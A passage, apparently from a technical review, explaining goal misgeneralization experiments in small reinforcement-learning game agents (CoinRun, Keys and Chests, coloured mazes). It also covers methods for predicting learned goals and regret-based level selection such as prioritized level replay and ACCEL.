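Keys and Chests, which the researcher Matthew Barnett first suggested, has a different kind of fixed feature. Langosco and colleagues built it from Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem. In their version, any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up the key. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens but not for picking up keys.

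The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In a level with four keys and eight chests, the agent can open only four chests, so every key is worth fetching. The test levels reversed the ratio. With eight keys and four chests, half the keys are useless, but the trained agent went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, shown in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on that while chests remained unopened.

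Collecting spare keys does little harm by itself. If it delays the last chest by 100 steps, discounting reduces the reward for that chest by about 10%. The agent loses much more when it keeps trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory and never opens the remaining chests.

Collecting keys also fits training less exactly than running right does in CoinRun, because an agent that collected keys and never touched a chest would earn nothing. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it picks up keys more often than it opens chests. Similarly, the agent in Shah and colleagues' grid game preferred shields to apples. In both games, the agent kept pursuing an object that had been useful in training after it stopped being useful. A designer who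 checked only where the generator puts things could overlook this kind of fixed feature, because the positions of the keys and chests varied while the ratio between them stayed the same.

### Tests built to separate two goals

In all four experiments, the researchers knew what had stayed fixed in training and built a test around it. This is a good way to find out whether an agent can learn a proxy goal, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would pursue the wrong goal after a change that wasn't chosen to expose it. For instance, if only the background or the style of the platforms changed in CoinRun, the coin would still be at the end of the level, and the agent could still reach it by running right.

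The agents were also small, and each was trained from scratch on a single game. Mini and colleagues put the maze network at 3.5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while today's language models have billions. The networks that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory, although Shah and colleagues saw the same failure in CoinRun with a network that did. An agent that had already learned about coins or cheese elsewhere might favour a different goal after training on the same levels, but these experiments didn't test that.

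### The actor and the critic

The networks in these experiments have two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each move, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the algorithm makes a move more probable if it turned out better than the critic's estimate and less probable if it turned out worse. The critic has no effect on the agent's moves during a test. Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun the two outputs were inconsistent about what is valuable, even though both draw on the same layers for processing the picture.

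Langosco and colleagues first compared the critic's estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In training, the coin had always been next to the end wall, so a critic could predict reward just as well from the wall. The researchers also mapped which parts of the picture most affected the critic's estimate. The maps highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but they are weaker evidence because they sometimes highlighted enemies and saws too. The researchers accept that the coin might still have had some importance.

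The researchers made the end wall permeable to find out what the actor was pursuing. If the actor had shared the critic's preference for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back to it. Instead, it kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the rewarded coin usually was in training.

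This result counts against the idea that the actor was heading for a tall, left-facing wall, since it didn't stay at the wall when it could go further. It is weaker evidence that the actor had any destination. No training level had anything beyond the wall, and the actor had always made progress by running right, so a habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour. The maze agents provide better evidence of a goal because they had to find a new route each time.

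Someone who inferred the CoinRun agent's goal from its critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that disagreements between the critic and the policy could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned to value the right thing. In that case, checking the critic would wrongly reassure the designer.

### Agent or device?

Langosco and colleagues also wanted a test for goal misgeneralization that didn't depend on somebody watching an agent and deciding that it looked purposeful. They adapted a method that Laurent Orseau and two colleagues published in 2018. It is the calculation behind the earlier figures for a small maze, and it compares two explanations of a path τ. Either the policy is an agent trying to maximize some reward function R, or it is a device d, which follows a fixed rule from observations to moves and has no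 goal. Since nobody knows in advance which R or which d is the right one, the method averages over all the candidates:

$$P_A(\tau)=\sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R),\qquad P_D(\tau)=\sum_d w(d)\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

P_A is the probability of the path if the policy is an agent, and P_D is its probability if the policy is a device. The weights w are how plausible each candidate is before the path is seen. By this definition, a policy's goal has misgeneralized if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average, P_A is larger than P_D for the paths it takes there. The same quantities can be used to find the goal R that best explains a path τ, since the probability of R after seeing τ is proportional to w(R) P(τ | R).

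They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid. The candidate goals were the squares the agent could reach, all equally plausible at the start. The calculation assumes that an agent heads for its goal but sometimes moves at random. It assumes that a device detects only the type of square in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and looks up its next move in a table, also with occasional random moves. The results below are the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

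| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Lost after starting somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the walk to the old place, the difference of 15.9 means the path is roughly eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. Three of the four rows have the same value in the final column, so that column can't distinguish a right goal from a wrong one, and the definition also requires low reward.

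The table shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but Langosco and colleagues generated these paths by rule rather than using a trained network. The walk to the old place is a shortest path to a fixed square, which they chose to match what they had seen in the maze agents. The lost policy moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the route it memorized. A trained network that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, like the one Mini and colleagues studied, would be harder to classify.

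The verdict also depends on which goals and devices are included as candidates. The only candidate goals here were places on the grid, so the calculation could not have shown that an agent was pursuing yellow things. The candidate devices could see only one square ahead. A device with access to its own position could use a table of moves, one for each square, to follow the same path to the corner as an agent, although each such device would get little starting weight because there are so many possible tables. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sensible starting weights for goals is generally hard, and that some systems, such as groups of agents, don't fit the division into agents and devices very well.

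The researchers didn't apply the calculation to their Procgen agents because the environments are too large for it. Instead, they inferred those agents' goals from how the agents behaved in altered levels. For CoinRun, they preferred "move right" to "move to the wall" as a description of the agent's goal because of how it behaved when the wall was permeable.

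## Which of several possible goals an agent adopts

If several goals earn full reward in every training level, the reward does not determine which one an agent learns. The agent still favors one when a test separates them. For instance, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and in testing it mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line. Later experiments suggest that the outcome depends partly on how the network receives the image, its random starting weights, what it learned earlier, and a tendency to find simple policies before complicated ones.

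### How an agent sees a yellow line

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek first repeated the yellow-gem test and found a flaw in it. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent, which leaves each square in the largest mazes two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking completely erased lines about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. An agent that went to the gem may often have been unable to see the red line.

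They therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with objects in pure colours and no dead ends, so that an agent could always walk around one object to reach the other. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000. They measured an agent's preference by how often it reached each object first in 1,000 unfamiliar mazes. Because an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, they counted 80% as a full preference. They also measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

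The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line and differed only in their random seed. Each then had to choose between a yellow gem and a line of a new colour.

| Colour of the line | What the 100 agents did |
|---|---|
| Red | Most strongly preferred the gem; several had no preference |
| Green | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Blue | They preferred the gem, and some lost much of their skill |

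The agents' choices depended on whether the line was red or green, which suggests that they hadn't simply learned to go to yellow things. The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for a bright spot in either the red or the green grid. Nothing in training favours one over the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that agents relying on the red grid went to the gem because a green line hardly shows up there, while agents relying on the green grid went to the green line. This explains the first group better than the second, since a yellow gem is also bright in the green grid. The second group may have chosen the line for its shape.

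So two goals that fit the training levels were "go to what is bright in red" and "go to what is bright in green". A designer listing the line's features would probably have written "yellow" and missed both goals.

The original generator randomized the maze's background textures, presumably for visual variety, and this also seems to have influenced which goal the agents learned. The textures' colours are not spread evenly over the three grids, which can make an object easier to pick out in one grid than in another. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more similar.

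The colour-grid explanation is incomplete. It implies that agents that preferred a green line to a red one should also have preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The two preferences were related, but one accounted for only 56% of the variation in the other. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned about both greenness and shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which is bright in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

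### The same training with another seed

The agents that chose the green line and those that chose the yellow gem had the same reward function, level generator and training algorithm. The random seed determined only the network's starting weights and which levels the generator produced. Many agents in both groups were fully competent, so a designer who looked only at their training scores could not have told them apart.

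Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer outcomes by training 512 agents on a white line, which is bright in all three grids, and giving each agent eleven different choices. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines were red, green or blue.

Anyone who searches this many measurements will find some unusual agents. Still, each preference was measured over 1,000 levels, so the odd agent's preference for the gem is unlikely to be measurement noise. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a designer who retrains ten times has about a 2% chance of seeing one. The designer would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance.

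### Features that are easier to learn

When the rewarded line is always yellow, its colour and its shape predict reward equally well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the right answer from how available it is, meaning how likely a network is to use it beyond what the statistics alone would suggest. Networks sometimes rely on the more available feature even when it predicts less well. The study found that this bias was greater in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and greater still in deeper models.

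A feature's availability may depend partly on how much of the image it changes. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) trained networks to sort handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, with colour matching the class 90% of the time. Colour accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the pixels, and the networks learned it early, even though the digit's shape always identified the class. The networks were classifiers, so the result is only indirect evidence that agents also favour features that stand out.

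In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and a fixed shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Twelve agents trained on one object each. The researchers then trained copies of each on a second object, either red or black, which made 96 more agents. For a later analysis they added agents that had trained with decoys, for a total of 298. They tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that no training goal had.

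The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training, so nothing had required their choices in these tests to be consistent. To check whether they were, the researchers scored each object for each agent using the Elo method, which is used to rank chess players. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The predictions would have been less accurate for an agent with circular preferences or no preferences.

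Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Agents that trained on two objects in turn kept preferences from the first stage. One that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Agents came to value features that occurred in both stages more, and this hindered their learning of new ones. An agent that trained on a red cross after a different red object came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained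 on the red cross alone.

This matters to anyone who trains an agent in stages, for instance on easy levels first. The second generator may not have the first one's fixed features, but training puts little pressure on an agent to replace a goal that already works in the new levels. Brown and Young saw this in the training scores, which usually dropped when the goal object changed, but not in some cases where the new object had a feature the agent already pursued.

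A few toy models of reinforcement learning suggest why an agent's starting point matters. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple policy in which some actions had an extra trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common anyway if it was correlated with reward, but it could not spread if none of the available actions had it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, and *Physics of RL* finds that a motivation that is rare at the start can still come to dominate if the training is diverse enough. These models leave out almost everything about how real networks generalize, but in all of them, knowing which goals fit the training levels is not enough to predict which one the agent adopts.

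### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also developed latent policy gradients, a method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training history. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with a model of ten adjustable numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

An object is a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The ten numbers, w, start at a common value. A fixed table S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to others. The value of an object is

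$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot S w$$

Values then determine choices. If a maze contains objects a and b, the model takes the probability that the agent reaches a first to be

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v(a)}}{e^{v(a)}+e^{v(b)}+1}$$

where the 1 stands for the possibility that it reaches neither.

The method next simulates training on a goal object by changing w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach the object. An extra term, with strength τ, stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. If there is a second stage, the simulation continues from the w produced by the first. Finally, an outer procedure adjusts S, τ and the starting value, a total of 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents, until the predicted choices match the real agents' choices as closely as possible.

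In the simplest case, where w starts at zero and training on a goal object φ runs its full course without decoys, the value of any other object φ′ is

$$v(\phi')=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi}{\phi\cdot SS^{\top}\phi}$$

The table SSᵀ measures similarity between features. Its entry for a feature paired with itself shows how strongly that feature drives preferences: 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. The entries for pairs of different features are mostly smaller.

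Suppose an agent trains on a red cross and then has to choose between a black cross and a red diamond. The similarity between two objects is the sum of the entries for every pairing of their features. The red cross has a similarity of 12.6 to itself, 8.7 to the black cross and 3.7 to the red diamond. The fitted τ is 0.698, so 1/τ is 1.43. The black cross therefore has a value of 1.43 × 8.7 / 12.6, or about 0.99, and the red diamond about 0.42. With these values, the choice formula gives a 52% chance that the agent goes to the black cross, 29% for the red diamond and 19% for neither. In the full model, agents start with a slight aversion to all objects, which widens the gap.

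With a decoy, each step of the simulation adds value to the goal's features and subtracts value from the decoy's. If the goal is a red cross and the decoy is a red diamond, cross gains value, diamond loses value, and red gains little because both objects share it. Designers want this effect from a decoy, and the model predicted it well even when fitted only to agents trained without decoys.

Over the whole dataset, the model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent reached more often in 87.7% of pairs. This fell to 79.0% when the calculation left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures exclude near-ties and come from the data the researchers used to fit the model, but the model did almost as well on training histories it had not been fitted to. On those histories, the average distance between the predicted and observed probabilities was 0.153, compared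 with 0.368 for assuming that all outcomes were equally likely. The lowest error that any model with a single score per object could have achieved on the full data was 0.092.

A version that used only the last stage of training got 77.3% of pairs right, compared with 87.7% for the full version, so the earlier stage clearly matters. A version that used both stages but not their order got 87.1%. Order strongly affected some agents whose two goals shared a feature, but it made little difference overall.

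The researchers trained only one agent per sequence of goals and set of decoys, with one type of network in one kind of maze. The method therefore predicts what a training history tends to produce, but not how much the outcome varies between random seeds. It also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it would work poorly for an agent that liked red crosses but no other red objects or crosses.

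### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The finding that shape usually outweighs colour seems to contradict the yellow-gem result. Brown and Young attribute their finding about shape to the convolutional networks they used to process images, which are known to rely more on shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek used convolutional networks too, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation.

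The pictures also differed in resolution. In Brown and Young's mazes each square was 16 by 16 pixels, enough to tell a cross from a ring. In the largest mazes of the original yellow-gem test, an object was sometimes only one or two pixels, which leaves almost no shape to learn. The shapes were visible again in the simplified 5 by 5 mazes, but most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. The colours, the shapes and the details of the networks differed as well, and nobody has yet changed these one at a time to see which matters.

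The results are compatible if the goal an agent adopts depends on how available each particular feature is to its particular network. Brown and Young's agents show this, since they preferred the cross to red but red to the diamond. A designer therefore can't assume that agents generally prefer colour to shape, or shape to colour.

### The corner first and the cheese later

An agent may also adopt one goal before another because the first is simpler. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, using a simplified version of a maze from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an 11 by 11 grid with no inner walls. The generator places the cheese at random in a share α of the levels and in the top left corner in the rest. The mouse and cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, so the researchers could calculate a policy's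 regret exactly. Regret is how much less reward the policy earns than the best possible policy, averaged over the training levels.

With α at 0.6, agents typically went through three phases. At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, whatever was in the picture. Then it headed for the top left corner by a shortest path, passing through the cheese if it lay on that path. Finally, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret stayed roughly level within each phase and dropped quickly between them. Stopping the training run shown in the paper after 2,000 steps would have produced an agent that competently headed for the corner, even though most of its training levels had the cheese in a random place.

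Elliott and colleagues explain this order as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ. For a trained network, the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the regret by at most ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. A policy with a small λ is simple in the sense that many nearby weight settings produce about the same regret. To estimate λ, the researchers moved the weights at random near their trained values and recorded the average rise in regret.

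Their theory concerns an idealized learner that keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, this learner favours regions with a low value of

$$F_n = nG+\lambda\log n$$

where G is the regret. The first term grows much faster than the second, so regret matters more as the data accumulates. Suppose one policy is simpler but has higher regret by δG, while the other has a higher learning coefficient by δλ. The learner prefers the simpler, worse policy as long as

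$$\delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\delta G$$

and it switches at the number of episodes n\* for which n\*/log n\* = δλ/δG.

In 25 agents trained with α at 0.6, the estimates of λ averaged about 30 in the first phase, 126 in the second, when the agents headed for the corner, and 328 in the third, when they headed for the cheese. The last two differ by about 203. With that difference, if the corner policy's regret were 0.1 higher than the cheese policy's, the idealized learner would switch to the cheese policy after about 20,000 episodes. If it were only 0.01 higher, the switch would take about 250,000. If the cheese were always in the corner, the two policies would have equal regret, and the learner would permanently keep the simpler goal of reaching the corner.

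These figures illustrate the formula but don't predict when a real agent will switch. The agents played at least 9,600 episodes per training step, so the agent that was still heading for the corner at step 2,000 had played more than 19 million episodes. Real training adjusts a single setting of the weights a little at a time and can get stuck where the idealized learner would not. Elliott and colleagues leave the exact relationship between real training and the idealized learner as an open problem.

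The experiments confirmed the theory's qualitative prediction that λ should rise when regret falls, but they don't prove that simplicity caused the order. A mouse that moves at random will soon learn that going up and left earns reward, before it has learned anything about what cheese looks like, and this could produce the same order. The estimates of λ also fell late in the second and third phases while behaviour hardly changed, so λ depends on how a network implements a policy as well as on what the policy does.

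### How the share of random levels changed the path

When α was 0, agents learned to go to the corner and kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. When α was 1, nothing favoured the corner, and the corner phases did not appear. Between these extremes, Elliott and colleagues trained about 25 agents at each of twelve settings, combining four values of α from 0.4 to 0.7 with three discount factors γ.

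More random levels delayed the corner-seeking phase or removed it. A simple formula predicted the number of training steps between the first phase and the second to within about 9%:

$$\text{steps}\approx -180+688\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 delayed the start of corner-seeking from about step 850 to about step 1,060. In some runs with α at 0.7, the agent skipped corner-seeking and went directly to seeking the cheese. With γ at 0.99, where a detour reduces the return less, this happened in every run with α at 0.6 or 0.7.

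Even a large share of random levels did not guarantee the intended goal. In a follow-up study with α at 0.6, 9 of 105 agents had not reached the cheese-seeking phase when training ended after more than 16,000 steps. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. The games and training algorithms differ too much to compare the results directly, but a share of randomized levels that works in one environment may be far too small in another.

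### Which levels shape the network

The follow-up, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, asked how individual levels affect what a network learns. A susceptibility measures how much the complexity of one part of the network would change if a particular level became slightly more common. For a part C and a level s, it is approximately

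$$\chi_C(s)\approx\frac{\partial \lambda_C}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0}\quad\text{when training uses}\quad \Lambda_h=(1-h)\Lambda+h\,\delta_s$$

Here λ_C is the learning coefficient of that part alone, and δ_s is the distribution that always produces level s. A positive value means that more of level s would make that part more complex.

The susceptibilities revealed structure in the network before that structure affected behaviour. In the first phase the mouse ignored the picture, but the susceptibilities already separated levels where going up and left could reach the cheese from those where it couldn't. They also set apart a small group of the levels where this policy failed. In this group the cheese was next to the top left corner and the mouse started along the adjacent wall, so it would just miss the cheese on its way to the corner.

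When the researchers removed this group of about 20 of the 14,520 arrangements from training, the share of agents that reached the cheese-seeking phase fell from 91.4% to 67.0%. As a control, they instead removed the mirror-image levels near the opposite corner, and 89.0% of agents still reached that phase. So these rare levels helped agents move on from the corner, though a designer who judged levels only by their frequency would have thought them negligible.

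Agents that behave alike can also differ internally. When the cheese was always placed at random, most agents still handled one or two directions differently from the rest, for example levels in which the mouse started directly to the right of the cheese. The direction varied between runs and depended mainly on the network's starting weights, but the training distribution could also influence it. When the researchers devoted 30% of training to levels with the mouse to the right of the cheese, 77 of 100 agents handled only that direction differently, compared with about 15% under uniform training. Because all these agents went to the cheese, the results show that the generator affected how networks implement a goal, but not that it changed the goal.

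Elliott and colleagues also tried informally to use the susceptibilities to calculate a level distribution that would reshape the network in a chosen way, but they got no clear result. The method requires a lot of computation, and the researchers relied on calculating regret exactly, which is impossible in most environments.

### Predicting the goal from the generator

A designer who knows the generator can work out some of the goals that fit its levels and add levels that rule some of them out. Predicting which of the remaining goals an agent will adopt takes more information. The 100 agents trained on the yellow line shared a generator but made different choices about the green line, so a method that uses only the generator could at best have predicted how many agents would make each choice, not which agents would make it.

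Latent policy gradients come closest to a working forecast, but applying the method to a new game first requires a list of the relevant features and a collection of trained agents from which to learn how strongly each feature drives preferences. Brown and Young's list of colours and shapes worked in mazes they had built from those colours and shapes. The list would not have included brightness in the green grid, which turned out to matter in the yellow-line experiments.

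The local learning coefficient has a different limitation. The researchers estimate it from networks they have already trained, so someone who has only a generator doesn't know the coefficients of policies that no agent has learned yet. The coefficient can still help explain why an agent went to the corner first, and it gives a reason to expect a simple proxy goal to persist when the agent loses little reward by pursuing it.

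The most reliable way to predict which goal an agent will adopt in a small environment is probably to train many agents and test them. Training 100 agents in the 5 by 5 maze, at 40 minutes each, takes less than three days on one graphics processor. In the original maze, at 40 hours each, it would take about five and a half months. Even 100 runs would probably not include an agent with a goal that only one in 512 adopts.

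## Rare levels and choosing levels by regret

An agent that pursues a proxy goal loses almost no reward in training if levels where that goal leads to lower reward are very rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how common such levels must be to change an agent's goal. They also tested a remedy in which a second program looks for levels where the agent does much worse than it could and trains the agent on them.

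### A wrong goal that scores 0.98

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. This is the earlier condition for a goal to fit the training levels, applied to a single level. Practice in such a level, called an ordinary level from here on, gives an agent no reason to drop the proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal is not best for the intended goal. Other policies may still be best for both, because there can be several equally good ways to pursue the proxy. For example, a mouse might have two shortest routes to the corner, only one of which passes through the cheese.

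The risk arises when distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training and a large share β of deployment. Suppose an agent that pursues the proxy goal scores 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones, while the best possible policy scores 1 everywhere. If 2% of training levels are distinguishing, the agent averages 0.98, so a training run that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may return this agent. If 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the same agent averages 0.05 in deployment.

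The paper's first theorem generalizes this example. It takes rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a training method that may return any policy within ε of the best average score. If α ≤ ε, then one of the policies it may return pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and its score there satisfies

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \;<\; \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C$$

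where C is an amount by which some proxy-seeking policy falls short in every distinguishing level.

The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough to greatly reduce the failure. But if training ends early, the agent may be left with a simpler goal, such as reaching the corner instead of the cheese, as Elliott and colleagues found.

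### Minimax expected regret

The average score hides the failure because it weights each level by how often the generator produces it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging a policy by its expected regret instead, and by the levels where that regret is highest. In a single level θ, this is the policy's shortfall from the best possible expected return:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

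Imagine a program, which researchers call the adversary, that looks at a policy and chooses the distribution of levels on which its average regret is highest. The minimax expected regret objective is to find the policy that does best against this adversary:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\,G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The proxy-seeking agent in the example has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in distinguishing ones. The adversary would therefore choose only distinguishing levels, and the agent's average regret would be 1, no matter how rarely the generator produces those levels.

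By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the optimum for minimax regret is within ε of the best possible score on every deployment distribution. The agent sees the whole level, so some policy does as well as possible in every level and has zero regret whatever the adversary chooses. The optimal regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the deployment distribution. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best possible score on every distribution is within ε of the optimum for minimax regret.

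Choosing levels by regret rather than low reward matters because some levels are impossible. In one of the paper's experiments, about 18% of the ordinary mazes had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy scores zero in these mazes, so regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by selecting them. When the researchers had the adversary select for low reward instead, impossible mazes filled about 80% of its collection in most runs, and the agents did not even learn to solve ordinary levels.

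One of the guarantee's two important conditions is that the adversary finds the levels with the highest regret. If it can fall short of the maximum by up to η, the bound on the agent's shortfall grows from ε to ε + η. An adversary that misses the distinguishing levels in the example falls short by almost 1, which leaves no guarantee.

The other condition is that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. Suppose two mazes look identical to the mouse, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other. No policy does well in both, so some regret is unavoidable. If the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.5, a policy that needlessly loses 0.5 in some other maze still counts as optimal. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stall in this situation, because the adversary keeps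 choosing levels where the agent cannot improve. The paper gives a stricter objective and an algorithm that keeps improving the agent in the remaining levels.

### Prioritized level replay and ACCEL

Unsupervised environment design adapts the training levels to the agent as it learns. Dennis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, along with PAIRED, a method that trains the agent, a second agent, and a level generator. The generator earns reward for levels in which the second agent outscores the first, and the difference between their scores estimates regret. Generators trained this way tend to produce levels with too little variety, and later methods that collect and reuse randomly generated levels have usually done better.

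Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of these later methods. In prioritized level replay, the adversary keeps a buffer of levels, which held 4,096 in this study. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the generator, has the agent attempt them without learning, and estimates the agent's regret in each. The levels with the highest estimates stay in the buffer. In the other rounds, the agent trains on levels from the buffer, mostly those with high estimates, and the adversary updates the estimates. The agent can therefore train many times on a level that the generator produces only once.

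The other method, ACCEL, also edits levels. After each training round, it copies the levels the agent has just practised on and makes small random changes to the copies, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. Copies with high estimated regret go into the buffer. In the main experiments, each copy received twelve changes, none of which could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Editing could therefore produce distinguishing levels only from those ACCEL had already found.

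Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the hard part is knowing how well the best policy would do. The researchers compared two solutions. The sampled estimate uses the highest return that the agent has ever achieved in that level:

$$\hat G(\pi;\theta)=\hat V_{\max}(\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

where the last term is the current policy's average return. The solver-based estimate replaces the highest return so far with the true maximum, which a separate algorithm calculates from the map. For the cheese mazes this only requires finding the shortest path. For a game with keys and chests, the algorithm checks 21,600 possible orders of collection. Few realistic environments allow such a calculation, so the solver-based estimate indicates how well the methods could work if researchers could estimate regret better.

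### Results in three games

The researchers built simplified versions of the maze and key games from the Procgen experiments, on a 13 by 13 grid with randomly placed walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. In Cheese on a Dish, collecting the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets nothing.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which domain randomization worked |
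|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese in a random place | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

With fewer distinguishing levels than this, agents trained by domain randomization did well in ordinary levels but poorly in distinguishing ones. They still reached the corner or the dish, or collected surplus keys, so they had not simply become incompetent.

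The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked when 1% of the generator's levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with the solver-based estimate was robust in all three games at every share above zero. With the paper's settings, a run of domain randomization in one of the cheese games uses about 1.6 million mazes, and at the smallest share only about 16 of them would be distinguishing. Prioritized level replay with the sampled estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

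The methods worked by changing what the agents practised on. In almost every case, distinguishing levels were more common among the levels the adversary chose than among those the generator produced.

A regret-based run took about twice as long as domain randomization because the agent also had to attempt levels it didn't train on, so it might be fairer to give domain randomization more training. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers extended domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. Agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped pursuing the dish. With smaller shares, domain randomization at 1.5 billion steps still did not match most regret-based methods at 200 million.

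The shares in the table are specific to these games and to how the agents see them. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input is a stack of grids. The researchers showed the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in only one, to make the dish easier to learn about. When they showed the dish in only one grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Extra dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

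An agent could also do well on average and still fail on some levels. The researchers took one trained agent from each Cheese in the Corner setting and tested it with the cheese on each open square of a single maze in turn. Some agents had blind spots, squares where they did not reliably collect the cheese.

### When the agent has never succeeded

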